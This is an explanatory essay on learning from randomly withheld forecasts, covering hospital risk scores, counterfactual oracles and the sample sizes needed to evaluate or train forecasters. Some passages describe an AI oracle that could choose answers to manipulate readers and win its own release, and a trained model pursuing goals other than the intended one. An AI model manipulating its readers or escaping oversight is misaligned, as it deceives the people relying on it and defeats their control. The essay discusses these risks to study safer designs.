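# Learning from rarely withheld forecasts: how much data is needed and what withholding costs

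## Why some forecasts are withheld, and what is traded away

Some forecasts, which researchers call performative, change the events they are about. For example, a warning that a patient may collapse brings a nurse to the bedside, who may then prevent the collapse. People make such forecasts because they want to influence what happens, but that influence also makes the forecasts hard to learn from. Once people act on a forecast, the recorded outcome reflects both the original danger and the effect of the response.

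One remedy is to withhold a small random share of the forecasts. The forecaster makes and stores a withheld forecast, but nobody sees it until the outcome is known. A published forecast is one that people see and may act on. The forecaster's owners train and test it only on the withheld cases. Statisticians who build clinical risk scores and AI safety researchers have both proposed this, for different reasons. The drawback is that the people in the withheld cases get no warning.

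### How a forecast changes its own outcome

Suppose a hospital makes N = 100,000 forecasts a year, one per patient, of some dangerous event. Let x be what the hospital knows about a patient, such as age and test results. The risk without a forecast, f(x), is the probability of the event for a patient with x under usual practice. The risk with a forecast, g(x), is the probability for the same x when the hospital publishes the forecast and staff respond to it.

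| Patients | Number a year | f(x) | g(x) | Events if no forecasts | Events if all published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 95,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 950 | 855 |
| High-risk | 5,000 | 21% | 12.9% | 1,050 | 645 |
| All | 100,000 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Accurate forecasts prevent 500 events a year here, 405 of them among the high-risk patients.

Now suppose the hospital retrains its model on last year's records. In those records 12.9% of the high-risk patients had the event, so the new model gives such patients a risk of 12.9%. That figure correctly describes patients whose doctors had seen the old forecast of 21%, so it is a bad guide to who needs help. If staff respond fully only to forecasts above 15%, say, they stop doing so for these patients, whose risk goes back up to 21%. The next retraining raises the forecast to 21%, the full response returns, and the cycle starts again.

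Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, found this pattern under general assumptions. They supposed that every new score fits its data perfectly, and that a higher score leads to a larger intervention, which lowers the risk. Successive scores for the same kind of patient then swing above and below a single value. They may converge to it or settle into a permanent oscillation between two values. Even if they converge, the final score, which correctly predicts its own effect, does not in general lead to the fewest events for the effort spent.

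The definitions of f and g above follow *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025), which uses a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. In its deliberately exaggerated example, a group of patients has a 60% risk under usual care, and giving nearly all of them aspirin would cut it to 2%. A model refitted after that treatment estimates their risk at about 2%. This reassures doctors, and the patients' risk rises to perhaps 70%, higher than if no score had existed.

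A forecast can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that gives a transplant patient with lung failure a 9% chance of survival, in a unit that reserves its blood-oxygenating machines for patients above 10%. The patient goes without the machine and dies. After the model is retrained on such deaths, it puts the chance at 0%. Its accuracy record would not reveal the problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* characterises the models that still look accurate after deployment while doing harm, and adds that a drop in a model's ability to rank patients can be a sign that the model is helping. Accuracy on published outcomes can therefore make a harmful model look good or a helpful one look bad.

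Scotland's health service computes a monthly risk of emergency admission for almost the whole population, and family doctors can look up the scores. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained version 4 of the score on records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when version 3 was already in use. They warned that version 4 might understate the risks that doctors had acted on, and suggested showing doctors the higher of the two scores. This guards against false reassurance and makes the scores slightly less accurate, but it does not recover f(x).

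### What a random draw does

Under a withholding scheme, the hospital's computer makes and stores the forecast, q, before randomly deciding whether to show it. With probability p, the withholding rate, the forecast stays hidden; otherwise it goes to the ward. The expected number of withheld forecasts is n = pN, so at p = 1% the hospital withholds about 1,000 a year.

The draw depends on nothing about the patient, so the withheld patients are a fair sample of all patients. And nobody has read q, so q cannot have moved the outcome. Together these give

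P(event | x, q, withheld) = f(x), whatever q was.

Suppose the hospital scores each withheld forecast by its squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The expected error of a forecast q for patients of kind x is f(x)(1 − f(x)) + (q − f(x))². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when q = f(x). The forecast that minimizes the expected error for a high-risk patient is therefore 21%, not 12.9%.

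The forecast has to be made before the choice to withhold it, because a forecaster that could tell in advance which cases would count might do well on those and do anything at all on the rest. The choice also has to be random. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that it is not enough to use existing records of patients who received a score but no treatment. Doctors left those patients untreated for reasons, many of which were never recorded, so the patients are not a fair sample.

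Staff who have worked with a score for years may learn how it tends to rate patients and apply that knowledge to patients whose scores are withheld, so withholding a score may not remove all of its influence. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues treat this as another slow change in usual practice, which seems fair if the habit lasts. But f(x) then describes care on a ward that has used the forecaster, not care before it was introduced.

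### Random labels, oracles and holdout sets

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used random selection to save human attention. Christiano's undated Arbital essay, *Human in counterfactual loop*, describes an automated system that should do what a human overseer would tell it to do, but that makes far too many decisions for anyone to oversee. Whenever the system needs guidance, it has a small random chance, say 0.001%, of consulting the human, and in every case it acts on a prediction of what the human would say if consulted. At that rate the hospital would withhold one forecast a year. Christiano keeps the probability above zero because overseers get out of practice and the predictor needs examples. It might need very few examples if it already knows a lot about people, but many if it is weak.

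A companion essay, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, describes the same idea in terms of ordinary machine learning. People label a random subset of the cases a system meets in use, chosen only after the system has decided. If the learner cannot predict the choice, the labelled cases cannot differ noticeably from the others, so good behaviour on the labelled cases carries over to the rest. Christiano thought this was more than most present systems need, and valued it mainly as a method with little overhead that would still work for very powerful ones. Labels are scarce here because human time is expensive. In the hospital, the outcome is available without extra work, and the difficulty is keeping it unaffected by the forecast.

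Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, had manipulation in mind. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI that does nothing but answer questions. If its reward depends on what happens after people read the answer, it may do best by choosing answers that steer the readers. They assume the worst, namely that at least one possible answer would get the system released and earn it the highest reward available. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only on the random occasions when nobody reads its answer, which they call erasures. The reward is

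R = I · S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Without an erasure the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads a word, so a manipulative answer gains it nothing. With an erasure, an automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads it. For a yes-or-no event, that is f(x).

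Armstrong and O'Rourke require that, after an erasure, nobody put the same question to a second oracle, because the second oracle's answer would then influence the outcome. A hospital could easily break this condition, for example if a doctor who finds no forecast on the screen runs a rival score. A commenter on Wei Dai's post, discussed next, raised a version of this problem with many parties. If several groups run their own oracles and draw their erasures independently, each oracle learns from outcomes that the others' published answers have shaped.

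*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) gives the most useful restatement for counting data. It describes the oracle without needing rewards, as a supervised learner that never stops learning, does not influence its labels, and trains on randomly chosen cases. An "erasure" just means that the current case becomes a training case, so how much an oracle can learn from rare erasures is an ordinary question about sample size. Wei Dai did not accept that the design is simply safe, though. Training might produce a model that pursues something other than low error on the current case, and a model may perform very badly while it is still adjusting to a changed world.

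More recent proposals for non-agentic AI are meant to work without actually erasing forecasts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking an AI for the probability of an event on the supposition that its output is deleted immediately. It acknowledges that if this supposition contradicts everything in the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer can pass. Withholding some forecasts solves this problem because it makes the supposition true in some cases. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a stricter design, which trains on a fixed dataset and does not feed the consequences of the predictor's own deployment back into the current run. The concern is that selecting models by their error on those consequences would create pressure to steer the world.

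In medicine, the remedy is called a holdout set. Liley and colleagues proposed it briefly in 2020, comparing it to a clinical trial and noting that it calls for ethical care because its members lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues developed the proposal and worked out how large the set should be. In their version, nobody calculates a score for the held-out patients. This makes little difference to the learning, as long as the hospital keeps x and can compute the score afterwards.

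### The 26-company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated their design with a small experiment in which the oracle had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody sees the prediction, company number i earns 26 − i, so these natural profits run from 25 down to 0. When the prediction is public, investors and customers react to it, and the company earns 70% of its natural profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company with a natural profit of 6 and a published prediction of 6 earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

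The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input specified which company the question was about, and it learned only from erased episodes. Its mean squared error went to zero on erased episodes but not on published ones.

The remaining error can be calculated from the set-up. Once the oracle has learned a natural profit π exactly, the published profit is 0.7π + 0.6π = 1.3π, so the prediction is off by 0.3π and the squared error is 0.09π². The average of π² over the whole numbers from 0 to 25 is 5,525/26 = 212.5, so the mean squared error levels off at 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19. Further training on erased episodes will not reduce this error, which corresponds to a typical miss of more than 4 on profits that average 12.5.

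Retraining on published profits instead would remove this error, but it would also change the companies' profits. For the company with a natural profit of 6, the prediction would climb from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and so on towards 10.5, the only prediction that comes true when announced. At that point the oracle would be perfectly accurate, but its announcement would have raised the profit to 75% above the natural one.

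Heitzig's objection to counterfactual answers, in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026), is roughly that anyone who reads such an answer knows its premise, "nobody reads this", is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. Heitzig would rather have an answer that stays true once announced. There may be several such numbers, and an oracle free to choose among them can influence the world through its choice, so Heitzig proposes reporting a set of values fixed by a rule. For the company above, the set would be the interval from 6 to 10.5, if investors react to a range as they would to some number inside it.

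Whether the objection matters depends on what the forecast is for. A manager planning next month's beds needs g(x) and would be misled by f(x). The hospital service, however, is meant for a nurse deciding whom to visit, who needs f(x) because g(x) is low for the very patients whom a visit saves. Even Heitzig's interval starts from the risk when no information is given, which someone has to estimate.

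A quick reading of the results plot can make the data requirement look smaller than it is, because the horizontal axis counts only erased episodes, the only ones the oracle learns from. At p = 1%, only one episode in a hundred is erased, so the 500 erased episodes between marks on the curves would require 50,000 forecasts, or half a year at the hospital's rate. The task was also very easy. Natural profits had no noise, so a single erased episode per company contained everything there was to learn. A patient, by contrast, either has the event or does not, and one such outcome is very weak evidence of whether the risk was 1% or 21%.

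### What the hospital gives up at 1%

Each patient whose forecast is withheld represents a number of patients in the whole population. That number is the patient's importance weight, which is one divided by the probability that the forecast was withheld. At p = 1%, each of these patients has a weight of 100, so 20 events among them in a year imply an estimated 2,000 events a year if nobody had a forecast.

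Weights are needed when the probability of withholding differs between patients. Suppose the hospital withheld 1% of its low-risk forecasts and 4% of its high-risk ones. It would expect 9.5 events among 950 low-risk patients and 42 among 200 high-risk patients. The raw rate, 51.5 in 1,150, is about 4.5%, more than double the true rate, because high-risk patients are over-represented. Weighting low-risk patients by 100 and high-risk patients by 25 gives 950 + 1,050 = 2,000 events in 100,000 patients, which is the correct 2%.

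At the uniform rate of 1%, the hospital withholds 1,000 forecasts a year, about 950 for low-risk patients and 50 for high-risk patients. It expects about 20 events among these patients, compared with 15 if it published their forecasts. Warnings would therefore have prevented about 5 events a year, 4 of them among the high-risk patients, but nobody can identify those events afterwards.

Lowering p reduces both the harm and the evidence. At 0.1%, the hospital would have two events a year to learn from and would cause one avoidable event every two years. At 10%, it would have 200 events a year to learn from, 50 of them avoidable. Whatever the rate, a warning would have prevented about one in four of the events the hospital learns from.

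## Working out how many withheld outcomes are needed

The number of withheld outcomes needed depends on what the hospital wants to learn. At a withholding rate of 1%, it needs about three years to estimate its average risk without a forecast to within half a percentage point. It needs a little over six years to detect that its warnings prevent events, and about sixteen to tell an accurate model from one that retraining on published outcomes has made inaccurate. These figures assume that the risks stay the same for that long, but the risk without a forecast may well drift, meaning change over time.

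### Estimating an average risk

Suppose n withheld patients have an average risk f. The share of them who have the event will differ from f by chance, and its standard error, the typical size of that difference, is

√( f(1 − f) / n ).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error for any test of a language model that scores each case 0 or 1, and the arithmetic is the same for patients. The observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true share in about 95% of samples. If a hospital withholds 1,000 forecasts in a year and sees 20 events among them, then f = 2% and n = 1,000, so the standard error is 0.44 percentage points and the margin is about 0.9 points either way. The hospital can say only that the risk is probably between 1.1% and 2.9%, a range that includes 1.5%, the rate when it publishes every forecast.

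Solving for n gives n = 1.96² f(1 − f)/E², the number of cases needed for a chosen margin E. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) lists this formula for surveys. The hospital needs about 3,000 withheld cases for a margin of half a point and about 12,000 for a quarter of a point, because halving the margin takes four times the data.

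When the event is rare, 1 − f is close to 1, and the standard error as a fraction of the risk is roughly 1/√(nf). The product nf is simply the expected number of events. Twenty events therefore give a standard error of about 22% of the risk, whether they occur among 1,000 patients or 100,000. The hospital's two groups of patients show how little the event-free cases add:

| Withheld in a year at 1% | Cases | Expected events | Risk and 95% margin | Margin as a share of the risk |
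|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 950 | 9.5 | 1.0% ± 0.6 points | 63% |
| High-risk | 50 | 10.5 | 21% ± 11.3 points | 54% |

Although there are 19 times as many low-risk cases, the hospital's estimate of their risk is slightly less precise relative to its size. The range for high-risk cases, about 10% to 32%, still includes 12.9%, the misleading figure that a model learns from published outcomes, so one year of withholding 1% of forecasts is too little to expose the error.

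Statisticians who check medical risk models on new patients therefore measure sample size by the number of events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, drew samples of various sizes from a large real dataset and compared how the measured performance of six published models varied. They concluded that such a check needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a similar rule, with more than 250 events preferred for detecting small but important differences. At 20 events a year, the hospital would wait five years for 100 events, ten for 200 and more than twelve for 250.

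Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise against such rules of thumb and instead calculate the sample size from the model and setting. In the hospital, five years of withholding would yield 250 high-risk cases and a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 21% from 12.9%. The hundred-event rule happens to work here, but it would not if most of the events came from low-risk patients.

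### What zero events can rule out

At a withholding rate of 0.1%, the hospital would have 100 withheld cases a year, with two expected events and a 13% chance of seeing none. If the true risk is r, the probability of no events in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples of more than 30. If the hospital saw no events in 100 cases, the upper limit on the risk would be about 3%, so it could not exclude the true risk of 2%.

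Observing no events does rule out large risks. The rule also works within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for side effects of drugs. If none of 50 high-risk patients had the event, the upper limit on their risk would be 6%, which would rule out a risk of 21%. Someone who wants more than 95% confidence can replace the 3 with a larger number (4.6 for 99%), and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* argues for that flexibility.

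None of this helps if staff miss events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly anyone looked for adverse events when a study reports none. This matters for withholding because nurses may watch a patient less closely without a forecast on the screen, and record fewer of the milder events. The hospital needs to detect outcomes in the same way for withheld and published cases.

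### Detecting that forecasts change outcomes

To find out whether its warnings work, the hospital compares the event rate in withheld cases with the rate in published ones. Let f and g now stand for the average risks in the whole population, 2% and 1.5%, and let there be λ published cases for each withheld one. The variance of the observed difference is

[ f(1 − f) + g(1 − g)/λ ] / n.

At p = 1%, λ is 99, and the published cases contribute less than 1% of this variance. The rest comes from the withheld cases, so publishing more forecasts would barely reduce it.

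A test of this kind can go wrong by raising a false alarm or by missing a real effect. The usual convention allows a 5% chance of the false alarm and asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. The number of withheld cases required is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ f(1 − f) + g(1 − g)/λ ] / (f − g)²,

which is the formula in *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* without its term for clustering. For the hospital it gives about 6,200 withheld cases, with 124 expected events where warnings would have left 93.

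Other versions of the calculation give somewhat different answers. *Statistical primer* uses the two groups' combined rate for the false-alarm part, which gives about 5,100 when adapted to a 1:99 split. A common correction for counts being whole numbers raises the 6,200 to about 6,400. A sensible plan would allow for 6,500, or six and a half years.

After one year the power is only about 20%, so four times out of five the hospital would find no significant difference, even though its warnings prevent a quarter of all events. A significant result after one year would exaggerate the benefit, because the withheld group's event rate would have to be at least about 0.9 percentage points above the published group's, nearly twice the true difference. Naqvi and colleagues warn of this exaggeration in small studies generally.

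The hospital also can't run the same test every month and stop at the first positive result, because each extra look adds a chance of a false alarm. It needs a sequential test, which sets stricter limits to allow for repeated looks. Jafari, Ayatollahi and Behboodian (2006) simulated such tests in *Sequential boundaries approach in clinical trials with unequal allocation ratios* and found that moving from a 1:1 to a 2:1 split raised the required sample size by 12%, with or without sequential testing.

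That increase is large at 99:1, but the extra forecasts are published ones, which the hospital would have made anyway. The two designs compare as follows at 80% power.

| | Half withheld | 1% withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld cases | 10,800 | 6,200 |
| Published cases | 10,800 | 614,000 |
| Time at 100,000 forecasts a year | 11 weeks | 6.2 years |
| Events that warnings would have prevented | 54 | 31 |

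Compared with a trial that uses equal groups, rare withholding leaves about 40% fewer people without a warning but takes almost thirty times as long to give an answer. The better choice depends on what the hospital would do with an early answer. If it seriously doubts that the warnings do any good, the shorter trial may be kinder than waiting six years to find out.

### Assigning predictions by coin toss

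*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) showed that randomising published predictions also lets an analyst identify their effects, and explained why organisations avoid doing so. A lender, for example, would have to assign interest rates at random to learn how they affect repayment.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, worked out how many cases this approach requires. Their method gives each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin, whatever its features, and then applies a chi-squared test to see whether the two groups have different outcomes. They intend it for use before anyone deploys a model. If the event has probability α₀ after a prediction of 0 and α₁ after a prediction of 1, their formula for the number of cases in each group is

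N = 3.841 × [ 2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)² ] / [ 2(α₀ − α₁)² ],

where 3.841 is the value that the chi-squared statistic must exceed for significance at the 5% level.

The formula gives too small a sample size. In their proof, Gower-Winter and Krempl calculate the test statistic from the average table of outcomes and set it equal to the significance threshold, 3.841. But real samples vary around that average, and about half of them will fall below the threshold, so a study of this size has about 50% power. For 80% power, the planner has to multiply N by 7.85/3.84, or roughly two. With the hospital's rates of 2% and 1.5%, the formula gives 5,300 per group, compared with 10,800 in the table above.

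The formula also doesn't suit a rare-withholding scheme, because it assumes two groups of equal size. The two errors happen to nearly cancel for the hospital, where comparing 5,300 withheld cases with 99 times as many published ones gives about 74% power.

Gower-Winter and Krempl ran simulations that do not depend on the formula. They tried many pairs of α₀ and α₁ with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases per group, running each combination 25 times and recording how often the test found the effect. With 10 cases per group it found only very large differences, and even 10,000 were not enough when α₀ and α₁ were nearly equal. They use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the pairs that the test cannot tell apart with a given number of cases. For events that happen about half the time, the smallest difference that the test detects in half of its runs works out at 44 percentage points with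 10 cases per group, 14 with 100, 4.4 with 1,000 and 1.4 with 10,000. Because they draw the boundary of each region with their own formula, a pair just outside it still has only an even chance of detection.

They also tested the method on six public datasets with artificial effects added, and on real records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed items on the page at random. For the website records, they treated an item's position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They found an effect in the full men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's. In random samples of 100,000 men's records, however, the test detected the effect only 52% of the time, and in samples of 1,000 only 5%. When they discarded most of the records without a click, so that clicks and non-clicks were equally common, the test detected it in 23% of samples of 1,000. This illustrates well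 that events, here clicks, carry most of the information, but it is little evidence of how forecasts change behaviour, because page position is not a forecast.

In a hospital, telling staff at random that a patient is or is not in danger would be far worse than telling them nothing. It would also answer a different question, because it compares two published predictions and never observes f(x). The method also compares only averages, so if a warning helped some patients and harmed others equally, the test would show no difference. As Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge, a negative result therefore does not show that predictions have no effect.

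### Comparing two models

Suppose the hospital has two models. Model A gives the correct risks without a forecast, which are 1% and 21%. The hospital trained model B on published outcomes, so B gives 0.9% and 12.9%. The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared error described earlier, and lower is better. On withheld cases, the expected score is 0.0177 for A and 0.0180 for B.

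The difference is tiny because the models almost agree about the 95% of patients who are low-risk, although B understates the danger to the rest by 8 points. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which half the questions are about coin tosses and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but does moderately well on the tosses looks better, with a lower score of about 0.1.

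If both models forecast the same withheld patients, the hospital can subtract their squared errors patient by patient. For a patient with risk f and forecasts a and b, the difference has

mean (b − f)² − (a − f)² and variance 4f(1 − f)(a − b)².

MacKay (2025) derives both expressions in *Who has the best probabilities?*. With the same 5% and 80% as before, they imply that the hospital needs about 16,000 withheld cases to show that A is better. The 800 high-risk patients among them provide nearly all the evidence.

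Miller recommends pairing as a way to reduce noise without collecting more data, and in one of his examples it cuts the variance by a third. It cuts the variance by much more here because the two models are scored on the same outcomes and mostly make the same forecasts. If the hospital tested each model on a separate set of withheld cases, it would need about 2 million cases per model.

Forecasters on other subjects face easier versions of this problem, in which the improvement to be detected is much larger than the hospital's 0.00033. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses the same variance formula to plan a contest in which AI agents forecast questions from a prediction market. Detecting an improvement of 0.02 in the Brier score over the market's own price takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting an improvement of 0.01 takes about 1,400. These figures assume events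 with even odds and forecasts that typically differ from the market by 15 points.

People routinely read too much into small margins. MacKay won a 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament at the University of York by 0.002 over 64 matches. By MacKay's own rule of thumb, a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the lead is more than 0.02, so this win was probably luck.

The hospital would need only a quarter of the data if it checked directly whether the observed rate among high-risk patients matches model B's forecast of 12.9%, instead of comparing the models' scores. Forecasts of 21% and 12.9% earn equal average scores if 17% of these patients have the event, so comparing scores tests whether the true rate is above or below 17%. The true rate is only 4 points from 17% but 8 points from 12.9%, so the direct check has a larger difference to detect. It takes about 200 high-risk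 cases, or four years at p = 1%. Withholding high-risk forecasts more often would shorten the wait, and careful use of published outcomes might too. The hospital should choose the groups to check in advance, because a search through many groups will turn up some mismatch by chance.

### Outcomes that are linked or late

All of the calculations so far treat each patient as a separate piece of evidence. Patients on one ward share nurses, equipment and infections, so their outcomes tend to be alike. Statisticians measure the likeness by the intracluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if patients on a ward are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all have the same outcome. With m withheld cases per ward, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect,

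1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. When ρ = 1, this size equals the number of wards, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out.

How much clustering matters depends on how patients are chosen. If the computer picks them one at a time, withheld and published patients come from the same wards in the same proportions, and clustering has little effect on a comparison within the hospital. It becomes a problem if the hospital wants to apply its results to other wards or other years, and a bigger one if staff, for convenience, switch off the forecasts for a whole ward at once. Suppose they do this for 20 groups of 50 patients a year, with ρ = 0.05. The design effect is 3.45, so the 1,000 cases provide as much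 information as 290 independent ones. The margin on the 2% risk grows from 0.9 points to 1.6, and the time needed to detect the warnings' effect rises from six years to 21.

The value of ρ is hard to guess in advance. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values lie between 0 and 0.20, which for groups of 50 gives a design effect anywhere from 1 to 10.8. *Practical health co-operation* treats values from 0.001 to 0.08 as plausible for a trial among Norwegian family doctors, which with 150 patients per cluster gives a design effect from 1.15 to 12.9. In real language-model tests, Miller found clustered standard errors up to three times the naive ones, so clustering can cut the effective number of cases to a ninth.

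When comparing models, the hospital should apply the correction to the differences in score. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also notes that a single ρ is an approximation if some clusters are more uniform than others. It suggests comparing the result with that of Miller's formula, which adds up the correlations directly from the data.

Late outcomes also shrink the sample, and they can bias it. Gower-Winter and Krempl leave them out of their analysis, noting that an experimenter must either wait or test only the cases whose outcomes have arrived. Testing only those cases can skew the estimate. Suppose the hospital's event can happen at any time in the 90 days after a forecast. At the end of a year, about 250 of the 1,000 withheld cases are still within their 90 days. An event is recorded on the day it happens, but a non-event can't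 be recorded until day 90, so the outcomes that arrive early are all events. If the hospital analyses every case with a known outcome, its estimate of the risk will be too high, at about 2.3%. If it counts the cases still without an outcome as event-free, the estimate will be too low, at about 1.75%. The hospital can avoid both biases by using only the 750 cases whose 90 days have passed, including those whose event came early, but the margin of error will be wider.

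### Forecasts about one shared event

Some forecasts are about a single event that affects everyone, such as an election or a shortage of hospital beds. Withholding such a forecast from 1% of readers doesn't produce an unaffected outcome, because the other 99% still react and change it. The forecaster has to withhold the forecast from everyone, and each forecast withheld this way provides one outcome.

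Suppose the hospital also publishes a weekly forecast of whether its emergency department will overflow. At p = 1%, it would withhold about one of these forecasts every two years, since it makes only 52 a year. Collecting 30 outcomes would take nearly 60 years, regardless of how many people read the forecasts.

Splitting the event into parts helps less than one might hope. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, consider a forecaster who predicts K states in each of T elections. If σ² is the variance of a single result and ρ the correlation between a forecaster's successes in different states in the same year, the variance of the measured accuracy is

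σ²(1 − ρ)/(KT) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding states reduces only the first term. This is the design effect again, with the election as the cluster. If ρ were 0.5, fifty states would provide about as much information as two independent results.

Grimmer and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, for a 95% chance of having a better record than someone tossing a coin. Distinguishing a perfectly calibrated forecaster, who gives the winner an 89% chance, from a rival who says 85% takes 2,588 years. Grimmer and colleagues assume that every election counts towards the score. With a withholding rate of 1%, only one presidential election in a hundred would count, or one every 400 years. Election forecasts need a much higher withholding rate, or many questions with uncorrelated outcomes.

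## Training a forecaster on withheld cases only

If the hospital trains its model only on withheld cases, and withholds 1% of its forecasts, it needs about 100 times as many forecasts to reach a given accuracy as it would if it could train on every outcome. No training method removes this factor, and a poor one increases it. Starting from a model that is already nearly right reduces the number of forecasts needed by far more than improving the training method does.

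### Three ways to handle published cases

Most forecasters learn by gradient descent. After each case, the training program calculates the gradient, meaning how fast the error would change with each of the model's parameters, and shifts the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Let u be the gradient for one parameter, calculated from an outcome that no forecast has influenced. The program can follow any of three rules:

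| Rule | Update after a withheld case | Update after a published case | Average update per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give published cases zero reward | u | 0 | p E[u] |
| Skip published cases | u | none | p E[u] |
| Skip them, and divide the rest by p | u/p | none | E[u] |

The counterfactual oracle uses the zero-reward rule, since its reward formula multiplies the score by 1 if there is an erasure and by 0 otherwise. The random draw does not depend on the patient or the forecast, so all three average updates point the same way. They differ only by the factor p, and when p = 1%, a learning rate (the size of the step) 100 times larger makes up for the difference.

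The noise is harder to make up for. Under the weighted rule, the update is u/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so its average square is E[u²]/p and its variance per forecast is

E[u²]/p − (E[u])².

Suppose the model gives high-risk patients a risk of 12.9% when the truth is 21%. With squared error, u is twice the difference between the forecast and the outcome (forecast minus outcome), which averages −0.162. With weighting, its variance is 69 at p = 1%, compared with 0.66 if every case counted. The hospital therefore needs about 104 times as many high-risk forecasts to average the noise down to the same level. Without weighting, the signal and the noise shrink in the same proportion, so the hospital needs just as many forecasts.

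Weighting can also make training unstable. At a learning rate of 0.005, plain skipping moves a 12.9% forecast 1% of the way towards each withheld outcome, to 13.8% after an event or 12.8% after a non-event. The weighted rule moves it the whole way, to 100% or 0%, and would overshoot at twice that learning rate. If every forecast has the same chance of being withheld, the hospital may as well skip published cases without weighting the withheld ones.

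With these 1% steps, the model needs 69 withheld high-risk cases to close half the gap between 12.9% and 21%. Collecting them would take five days if all outcomes were usable, but takes about 17 months at p = 1%. Even with more training, the forecast keeps fluctuating around the true risk, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. Smaller steps reduce this fluctuation, but the model then needs more cases to close the gap.

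### When a zero teaches the wrong thing

In ordinary supervised learning, giving a case zero reward has the same effect as skipping it, because an error multiplied by zero has no gradient. The two differ when the learner keeps a record of questions, answers and rewards and uses it to work out which answers earn the most, because a zero in that record looks like a real score.

The effect of the zero then depends on the reward scale. If the reward is minus the squared error, zero is a perfect score, so every published case counts in favour of whatever answer the forecaster gave. An answer it has tried 100 times at p = 1% has a 37% chance of never having been withheld, which would leave it with a perfect average score. If the reward is one minus the squared error, zero is the worst possible score, so published cases make good answers look bad.

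Recording zeros instead of skipping cases matters a lot when data is limited. With unlimited data it wouldn't matter, since the zeros shrink every answer's average reward by the same factor. Suppose the learner tries forecasts of 21% and 12.9% on different high-risk patients and compares their average rewards. If it records zeros, it needs about 40% more forecasts on the first scale and about ten times as many on the second. The learner eventually gets the comparison right, but if it acts on its record before then, it may keep choosing bad answers and take much longer to find the good ones.

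Some reinforcement learning methods avoid this problem. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) tests one that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer to a published question received zero reward, the differences would also be zero and the model would not change. Withheld outcomes also have the advantage that they can be used to score any forecast the model might have made, including ones it never stored, because no forecast influenced them.

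### Learning from a limited number of outcomes

*Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) shows how well any forecaster can do when it sees only a few outcomes. The forecaster makes T forecasts with the advice of K "experts", which here could be rival risk models, and sees m of the outcomes. Its regret is its total error minus that of the best single expert.

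The textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) gives a simple method. The forecaster keeps a weight for each expert and follows one at random, in proportion to the weights. After each forecast it tosses a biased coin to decide whether to look at the outcome. If it looks, it multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−ηℓ/p), where ℓ is that expert's error on a scale from 0 to 1 and η is the learning rate. If it doesn't look, it changes nothing. This is the weighted rule again, and its expected regret is at most

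T √(2 ln K / m).

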